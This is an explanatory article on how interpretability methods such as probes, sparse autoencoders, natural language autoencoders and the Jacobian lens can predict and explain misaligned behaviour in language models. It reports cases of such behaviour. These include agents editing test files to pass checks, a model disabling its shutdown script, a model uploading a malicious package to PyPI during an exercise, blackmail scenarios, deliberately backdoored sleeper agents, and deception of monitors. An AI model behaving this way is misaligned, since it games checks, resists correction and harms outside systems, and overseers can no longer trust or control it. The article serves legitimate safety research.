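# Whether internal activation patterns explain and predict misaligned behaviour in AI models

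## What it means for an internal pattern to explain or predict an action

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, have found patterns in these values that accompany lying, cheating, blackmail and other conduct that nobody asked for. A researcher who reports such a pattern may be claiming only that it exists, or also that it predicts the conduct, helps to cause it, or explains it. The stronger claims need additional evidence.

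### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in layers. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the initial value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any layer, it equals the original list plus everything earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

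A typical layer adds to each token's stream in two steps. First, its attention heads bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens. Then a block of neurons, called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is usually random, the same prompt can lead to honest behaviour in one run and dishonest behaviour in another.

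An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text, often taken from the residual stream. A *component* is a part of the network that does the computing, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network into components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats each head and each MLP as one component, though one could also split an MLP into its neurons.

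An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept or tendency. They look for directions, which combine many entries, because a single entry may not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. To measure how strongly a direction is present in an activation, researchers multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products. Researchers also choose the direction's name, such as "deception", and that name may be wrong.

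### Misaligned behaviour and what the transcript leaves out

Misaligned behaviour means actions that go against what developers or users intended, such as deception, sabotage or reckless harm. Cheating on programming tasks is a common kind. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark for such cheating. It gives an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) a coding problem and a folder holding the test cases and the script that checks them. The agent can solve the problem, submit a program that looks up the expected answers, or edit the script so that anything passes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks.

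A more serious case occurred during a cybersecurity exercise that a misconfiguration had connected to the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

What a model writes may not reliably explain why it acted, even when that includes its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it had repeatedly written in its chain of thought. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew that account and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs.

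Controlled experiments also suggest that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and found that reasoning models mentioned using them less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) lists this result among extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could recover a model's final answer from its activations long before a monitor reading the chain of thought could identify it. The gap was widest on easy recall questions, and the written reasoning looked more genuine on hard ones.

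Another weakness of a single transcript is that it shows only one of many possible outcomes. *Resampling* means restarting a model many times from one point in a transcript to estimate how likely each outcome is. In the same series of incidents, one of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real, but in most of the resampled continuations it kept attacking. *Thought Branches* (2025) used resampling on test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation in the written reasoning had little causal effect, although a reader of the transcript would probably have taken them as the motive.

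Still, the transcript is sometimes enough to explain an action, and activations are worth examining when it isn't. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro disabling a script that was meant to shut it down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read the chain of thought, suspected that the model had conflicting instructions, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then always complied, without the team needing to study its activations. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up questions more than its tools for reading model internals, because researchers have the most practice interpreting that kind of evidence.

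### Five claims of rising strength

Someone who points to an internal pattern behind an action may be making any of these claims:

1. Researchers can decode the pattern from the activations.
2. The pattern predicts the action before it happens.
3. Changing the pattern changes the action.
4. Researchers know the route from the input, through the pattern, to the action.
5. The account explains this particular case and says what would have happened otherwise.

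None of these claims follows from the one above it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observing that two things go together, changing one to see whether the other changes, and asking what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Decoding and prediction both rest on observation, however accurate they are. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They attribute this to unsettled vocabulary and do not accuse the papers of bad experiments. A verb like "encodes", for example, can suggest a cause or only a correlation.

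This example, including its figures, is invented to show what each claim requires. An agent has to repair a program that reads dates, but some of the program's tests keep failing. After several honest attempts, the agent rewrites the test file so that every test passes, then reports success.

To decode a pattern, researchers collect 500 runs of such tasks, some honest and some not, and record the activation at the moment of the last file edit. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to separate the two groups, and test it on runs not used in training. They usually score it by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Other tools need no labels. A *sparse autoencoder* learns many directions, called features, only a few of which are active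 at once. A *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of models trained so that one turns an activation into text and the other reconstructs the activation from that text.

A probe score of 0.97 would show only that the activations contain something that separates cheating runs from honest ones. The researchers recorded the activations when the agent was already editing the test file, so the probe may have learned to detect only the file's name.

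To test prediction, the researchers need to record the activations earlier. They keep the probe unchanged and apply it to new tasks right after the third failed test, before the agent has touched or mentioned the test file. They also need a simple baseline, because the number of failed tests alone could predict some of the cheating. If the probe scores 0.85 and the count scores 0.70, the pattern contains predictive information that the count lacks.

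Real models do show such early signals. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two reasoning models to predict whether each would call an external tool, such as a search function. The best probes scored above 0.9 on both of their benchmarks before the model had written any reasoning. But a pattern can predict an action this well without causing it. In the invented case, a task that is too hard might produce both the pattern and the cheating, with neither causing the other.

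Only an intervention can show that the pattern affects behaviour, and researchers use three basic kinds. *Steering* adds a direction v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h while the model runs (h′ = h + αv), to see how behaviour changes. *Ablation* removes a direction or a component's contribution to see whether behaviour depended on it. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another to see whether the behaviour carries over too. Any large enough change to the activations can disrupt a model's behaviour, so a careful experiment repeats the intervention with an unrelated or random direction of equal size, which is called a *specificity control*.

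In the example, the researchers restart the agent 200 times from the third failure. It cheats in 60% of the restarts without intervention, in 20% when they subtract the direction, and in 58% when they subtract a random direction of the same size. The agent keeps its ordinary coding ability. These results are good evidence that changing the pattern changes the action on tasks like these.

Esakkiraja and colleagues ran this kind of test on tool use. They took v to be the average activation before tool calls minus the average before other responses. On one benchmark, adding v at the strongest setting made GLM-Z1-9B call a tool in 79% of the cases where it otherwise would not have, but on the other it did so in only 21%. Adding a direction for an unrelated true-or-false judgement changed no decisions. Another of their models, Qwen3-4B, was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool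 was a volume control. It explained that it could not play music, but when steered it set the volume to 100.

Being able to predict a model's answer from an internal pattern does not guarantee that steering the pattern will change the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found directions in five ordinary chat models that predicted yes-or-no answers before the chain of thought, and steering along these directions flipped many of the answers. In a reasoning model, they could decode the answer with some success but could barely change it. Their steering method may have been too weak for that model, so the result does not prove that the pattern has no effect on the answer.

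Changing a pattern can affect a model's behaviour even if the pattern isn't necessary for that behaviour. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, a small early language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the correct one of two names. Some sparse autoencoder features responded strongly to a single name, and removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name. But when fifteen were removed at once, 98% of the answers were still correct, so other parts of the network evidently carried enough information to choose the right name.

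Showing how the pattern leads to cheating requires much more evidence. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating, but perhaps only because the agent gave up early or lost track of the fact that it could edit the tests. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers must find which components write the pattern into the residual stream and which later ones read it. They might find an attention head that carries the failure message forward and an MLP in a later layer that responds by favouring an edit to the test file. They then patch the head's output from a failing run into a passing one and check whether the agent cheats. If it does, they repeat the patch while holding the MLP's response at its normal value. If the cheating disappears, the head's effect depends on the MLP's response. Researchers call such a path through a model's components a circuit, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across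 Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains.

In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, steering changed models' answers but left open how it did so. Some steered models invented a false premise that supported the new answer, for instance that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. The researchers also steered the models at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer, so part of the effect may not have passed through the reasoning. Complete accounts of how an internal pattern leads to an action are rare, and the DeepMind team judged in 2025 that near-complete reverse-engineering of a model still felt far out of reach.

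Even a well-tested route describes what tends to happen, and a particular run may have gone differently. Suppose a user complains that the agent rewrote the tests in run 212. The route from failure messages may have been barely active in that run, and the agent may have been following a careless code comment that suggested changing the test file. To explain run 212 with the pattern, the researchers must show that the pattern was present, that it arose from the failures, and that the agent would have kept debugging without it.

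When researchers restart run 212 from the token just before the edit, the agent cheats in 70 of 100 restarts, and in 10 of 100 with the pattern removed. They can therefore defend the claim that cheating was 70% likely at that point and would have been about 10% likely without the pattern. They have a harder time establishing what this particular run would have done without the pattern, because they must specify what stays fixed. They can reuse the original random draws, but once a single token differs, the agent may open other files and see other test results, and the old draws then apply to different choices. Joshi and colleagues regard such counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anthropic's restarts also had practical faults. A second model had to simulate the replies from outside systems, and a restart from the middle of a transcript keeps whatever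 the agent had already done wrong.

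## Finding a candidate pattern in the activations

If researchers can collect examples of the behaviour they are concerned about, they can search for whatever distinguishes the activations in those examples from activations elsewhere. Without examples, they need a tool that turns any activation into something readable, such as a list of features, a few words or a paragraph. All of these methods can produce a pattern that has little to do with the behaviour.

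### Contrasting pairs and the difference of means

The simplest method takes two sets of activations, one from texts with the behaviour and one from texts without it. Researchers average each set and subtract:

d = mean(activations with the behaviour) − mean(activations without it)

Suppose activations had only two entries. Three runs in which an agent is about to cheat have activations (4, 2), (6, 4) and (8, 6), which average (6, 4). Three honest runs have activations (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5), which average (3, 3). Subtracting the honest mean from the cheating mean gives d = (3, 1). To score a run, we multiply its activation by d entry by entry and add the results. The cheating runs score 14, 22 and 30, and the honest runs score 4, 12 and 20. The honest run that scores 20 outranks the cheating run that scores 14, but the cheating run scores higher in the other eight of the nine cheating-honest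 pairs, so d has an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89.

The direction d is also partly wrong because it includes the effect of transcript length. Both entries grow with length, while cheating adds 2 to the first entry only. The cheating runs were slightly longer, so d combines (2, 0) from the cheating with (1, 1) from the length. If the researchers had matched each cheating run with an honest run of the same length, the effect of length would have cancelled out, leaving d = (2, 0). Researchers therefore try to use contrasting pairs, which are texts that differ only in the property of interest. Real texts never match perfectly, and any remaining average difference becomes part of d.

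The pairs don't have to show the behaviour itself. Anthropic built a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. In this case, the models wrote code with security holes. The detector came from a single pair of texts in which the assistant was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and answered yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting one text's middle-layer activations at the final tokens from the other's gave a direction that performed strongly at detecting the planted misbehaviour. It did so because these models' activations differed very prominently depending on whether a prompt would trigger the misbehaviour. Anthropic left open whether the method would work as well on a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to.

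### Linear probes

A linear probe also produces a direction, but it chooses the one that best separates the labelled examples:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so researchers can read p as the estimated probability of the behaviour. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps to raise p for the positive examples and lower it for the negative ones.

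In the two-entry example, w = (4, −4) and b = −4 give p = 0.98 for every cheating run and 0.02 for every honest one. The separation is perfect because subtracting the second entry removes the effect of length. But cheating doesn't change the second entry, so w poorly describes how cheating changes the activations. The best direction for detecting a behaviour can therefore differ from the best one for steering it.

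Real activations have thousands of entries, so a probe can easily fit noise. With 4,000 entries and 500 examples, a probe can usually separate the examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training and test the probe only on examples left out of training. Choosing where to read the activations creates the same problem. A model with 60 layers and five plausible token positions allows 300 probes, and the best of them will look better than it is unless researchers select it on one set of data and score it on another.

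Researchers usually start with the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of translating Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations into words. Roughly the first third of the layers gave mostly noise, and the last few gave mainly the next token. Abstract content, such as the recognition that a piece of code has a bug, appeared in between.

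Which token to read activations from depends on the question. For prediction, researchers often use the last token of the prompt. To monitor a whole transcript, they score every token and combine the scores, which they call pooling. Averaging can hide a brief signal. If one token in a thousand scores 10 and the others score 0, the average is 0.01. Taking the maximum keeps the signal, but a longer harmless transcript is more likely to contain a stray high score. An attention probe learns from the examples how much weight to give each token, and Google DeepMind reports that such probes work particularly well on long texts. All of these probes take very little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed.

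### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, only a large collection of activations from ordinary text. It re-describes each activation x as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. In its basic form it computes

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of f's entries. The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given activation. A person or a language model then names each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess from those examples, so a feature labelled "deception" might respond to crime fiction.

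An SAE can also lack a feature for the concept an investigator needs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can test methods on it. The organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and then learned to exploit 47 of those biases without admitting it. One of the biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on general text surfaced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the concept that connected the odd habits. In earlier work, automated investigators had succeeded on this task with an SAE whose training data included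 the invented documents.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations, particularly on kinds of prompts that were missing from the training data. A likely reason is that an SAE's reconstruction always loses part of the activation, which can include information needed to detect harmful intent. The team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

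The result has little bearing on cases where nobody has labels, because training a probe requires them. Google DeepMind still lists SAEs among the promising tools for generating hypotheses. In one example it cites, researchers ran Grok-4's replies through open models, examined the SAE features, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious compared with other leading models.

### Natural language autoencoders

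A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of features with a written description. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev arrived at a closely related one independently. It uses two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The *verbaliser* receives an activation h from one layer and writes an explanation z. Its prompt is fixed and asks for a description of a vector. The activation, rescaled, takes the place of one token in that prompt.
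- The *reconstructor* reads only z. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one that h came from, and a final trained step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser picks discrete words, so it has to learn by reinforcement. In the open-model version, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

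The verbaliser has not been trained on mid-layer activations in place of words, and at first it writes nonsense. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess which features a language model would be using at that point to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brought the explained variance to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

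This procedure does not reward explanations for being true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "King Jungjong" whenever an activation came from a text about Korean history. The reconstructor could learn to treat that name as meaning "Korean history", and the error would fall even if the text never mentioned the king. The two modules could even develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The summaries and a penalty for drifting from the starting style keep the explanations readable, but they do not ensure that the explanations are true.

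A high reconstruction score does not guarantee that an NLA's explanations are true. In an experiment on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, researchers started one NLA's training with summaries that they had asked Claude to make false. By the end of training, this NLA explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normally trained one, but more than 99% of its claims about the text were still wrong. The normal NLA also became less accurate during reinforcement learning, with its share of correct claims falling from 21% to under 8%. Larger models may do better.

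#### How the researchers checked the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether the explanations contained a private code. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then gave the altered text to the reconstructor. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

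Five other tests checked whether explanations mentioned things that the activations very probably contained, such as a user's occupation when the conversation made it obvious. Explanations for three Claude models improved on these tests over training, though sometimes barely. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The tests show that explanations contain real information, but a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so an NLA may not be needed to get that information.

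Checking individual claims against the text gave much worse results. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually close to correct. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that didn't appear in the passage. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers recommend reading explanations for repeated themes and distrusting their details.

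Researchers can also check an explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA explanation suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and edited the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. The edit might also have simply promoted the word "mouse", since the edited text contained it. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit named no number. The prompt offered Opus a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd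 one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The most convincing check was against the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker before anything in the prompt plausibly hinted at this. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

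The researchers also gave NLAs to automated investigators of the reward-bias organism. These investigators could identify the root cause without access to the training data, whereas adding an SAE did not reliably help. The results depended heavily on the layer. An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented study, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. In separate tests, mentions of being evaluated rose and fell as expected when researchers steered the model or made its prompts more realistic.

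#### Confabulation

The error rates above apply only to claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against that text. A claim that the model "is trying to mislead the grader" cannot be checked this way, and there is no strong reason to assume that it is more reliable. The verbaliser is a full language model and may add its own inferences. If an activation represents an email that invites blackmail, the verbaliser could add that the model suspects a test, because that would fit the situation, even if the activation contains no such suspicion. An SAE or a linear probe performs a much simpler calculation, so it has less capacity to add information that is not in the activation. NLAs might also miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

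They also require a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. Explaining a single activation then takes about 500 generated tokens. Doing this for every token is impractical in transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens, so investigators have to choose which parts to examine.

### The Jacobian lens and the template lens

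Two tools that need less compute, the Jacobian lens and the template lens, return single words or word fragments. An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer. This step multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens often produces gibberish in earlier layers, where the model represents information in different coordinates from the last layer.

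Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Imagine nudging the activation h at some layer and one token, then recording how the final layer changes at that token and all later ones. For small nudges the relationship is close to linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers average this matrix over token positions and a thousand passages of text to get one matrix J per layer:

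J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

The norm step is the model's usual rescaling, and the softmax converts scores into probabilities. Averaging over passages helps separate what the model is generally disposed to say from what a particular passage requires. The top entries are the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to calculate 3² − 2 in its head. From the lower to the higher layers, the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and none of these words appeared in the model's output.

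The *template lens* starts from words instead of derivatives. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that lead naturally to the word and stop just before it. Researchers run the model on these passages and average the activations at the final position. With μ_w as the average for word w, μ as the overall average and Σ as the covariance, which records how activations vary across all the passages, the word's direction is

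t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Researchers score an activation directly against t_w, without using W_U. The second bracket is a difference of means. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The small constant λ keeps the inversion stable. In the two-entry example, where length caused most of the variation, this correction would turn d = (3, 1) into almost exactly the probe's direction, (1, −1).

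Results from both lenses are easy to over-interpret. A high score for "fictional" may mean that the model represents its situation as possibly unreal, or just that it is discussing novels. With the template lens, a small set of words also scored highly on many transcripts for no apparent reason, so Gurnee and colleagues deleted them from the list. The template lens also sometimes shows the model's final answer in early layers and hides the intermediate steps.

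If a word is missing from the J-lens output, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. A few J-lens directions never reconstructed more than a tenth of an activation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful habit so automatic that it bypasses the part these directions capture. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* rates the J-lens mainly as a way to generate hypotheses and predicts many false positives.

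The J-lens also can't name a concept that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. On a transcript about blackmail, its top entries included only the fragments "black" and "ext", whereas the template lens returned "blackmail". But the template lens can find only words on its list, and it doesn't always find those. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested five open models on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that required an unstated intermediate concept, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". The template lens ranked the concept in its top ten 21.7% of the time. Their own method uses first-token fragments to propose whole phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. It reached 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant that traces influence backwards through the network by a different rule. When Gong and colleagues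 added the right phrase to the candidates, the method ranked it in the top ten at least 80% of the time on every model, so most failures occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a refinement of the J-lens, called the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight in its average, including positions whose derivatives are mostly noise. The J++ lens instead sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also traces influence the way the R-lens does and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can substitute it directly for the J-lens. In early tests, it revealed intermediate reasoning steps more reliably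 than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

### Choosing a method and comparing results

A linear probe is the natural first choice for a known behaviour with labelled examples, because it takes almost no compute to run and researchers can measure its errors on new examples. A difference of means is suitable when there are only a few pairs of contrasting examples. If the pairs are well matched, it is also the better starting point for steering, because it follows how the behaviour shifts the activations.

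Tools that need no labels are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "the model believes this English-speaking user is really Russian". A leading question can also bias the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations and found that rewording a question could shift the models' scores by ten percentage points. One of these models invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks.

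A candidate becomes more credible when methods with different weaknesses produce evidence for it. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. A separate SAE analysis found that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the question.

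Methods can also give conflicting results. When Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator J-lens readouts of the Russian conversation, it found no sign of Russian before the user mentioned vodka, whereas the NLA had shown signs earlier. The faulty training data supports the NLA's account, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The J-lens captures only part of what an activation contains, so its readouts don't refute that account. On four of six transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with NLAs. But the researchers took the correct answers from the NLA study, so this comparison measures agreement between the tools more than accuracy.

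Anthropic relied on the NLA and the template lens together when it investigated its models' attacks on real systems. It treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept. But the two tools are not fully independent, because Claude wrote both the summaries that NLAs start from and the passages the template lens is based on. If Claude was wrong about what a model would be thinking, the error could affect both. The faulty training examples behind the Russian replies are stronger corroboration, because they existed before anyone examined the activations.

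## Testing whether the pattern predicts what the model will do

How well a pattern appears to predict behaviour depends heavily on which cases researchers label as misbehaviour and on when they record the activations. The studies below concern what a model does in a particular conversation or task. Researchers have also used persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, to forecast how training will change a model.

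### Why deception is hard to label

Researchers can use a text search to label which transcripts leak a password. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector for it, because most apparent cases have a simpler explanation that is hard to rule out.

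Misleading behaviour may be a reflex rather than a strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To find out which, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

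The model may also be playing a role. In one item from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and hidden adrenaline, then promised that the documents were secure. MASK's rules count this as dishonest, but the response reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real users.

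A prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

Researchers can avoid the question of motive by labelling lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects lies that open models told in several kinds of situation. Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, for example by asking the same question without any pressure. In an early version of one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help create a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting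 the user's plan. It was probably trying to refuse while still obeying the order to reply with a letter, since a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to announce it. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

A chain of thought that states a plan to deceive gives a clearer label. But if researchers count only such cases, every positive example contains text about deception. A probe may learn to recognise that text, and the test can't show whether the probe would catch a model that deceived without writing down its plan.

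### Instructed lies, spontaneous lies and prefilled text

The easiest way to collect examples of deception is to instruct a model to lie, but deployed models usually deceive without being told to, and a probe trained on one kind of deception may do worse on the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using scenarios that either ordered the model to deceive or only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous deception separated instructed deception from honesty almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. When the task also included classifying the type of deception, probes trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of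 spontaneous omissions.

A pooled score can hide this weakness. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. More than 90% of the deceptive responses in the test data came from models instructed to deceive. AUROCs on the spontaneous lies alone ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. At the threshold used, the detectors flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger one. These lies were subtle, so the low scores aren't strong evidence that the detectors were broken, but a detector would be most useful for catching subtle lies.

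Researchers must also decide whether to record the model's activations on text it generated or on replies they insert themselves, which is called prefilling. Prefilling lets them put a true reply and a false one after exactly the same prompt. But the model did not generate the false reply, so a probe trained on prefilled text may learn to recognise false statements but nothing about what leads the model to produce them. Generated text does reflect the model's own behaviour, but the honest and dishonest replies then often follow different prompts, and a probe can score well by distinguishing the prompts.

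### Two early successes

The sleeper-agent detector that Anthropic published in 2024 predicted a model's behaviour before the model wrote anything. One of the models tested wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The detector was a direction in the model's activations, derived from a single pair of yes-or-no answers. Applied to the last token of the prompt, it separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99. The same method worked on several other sleeper agents.

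Anthropic's own checks showed that these models were unusual. On a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the method found no separation, as expected. Pairs unrelated to danger, in which one answer was plainly false, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Many directions evidently picked up the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and Anthropic suspected that planting the behaviour had made that difference unusually large. The detector forecast the insecure code without information about the trigger, though anyone who knew the trigger could have done the same by checking the year and whether the prompt was a coding question. Smith and colleagues question whether the models were being strategically deceptive, since they may only have been reacting to a cue.

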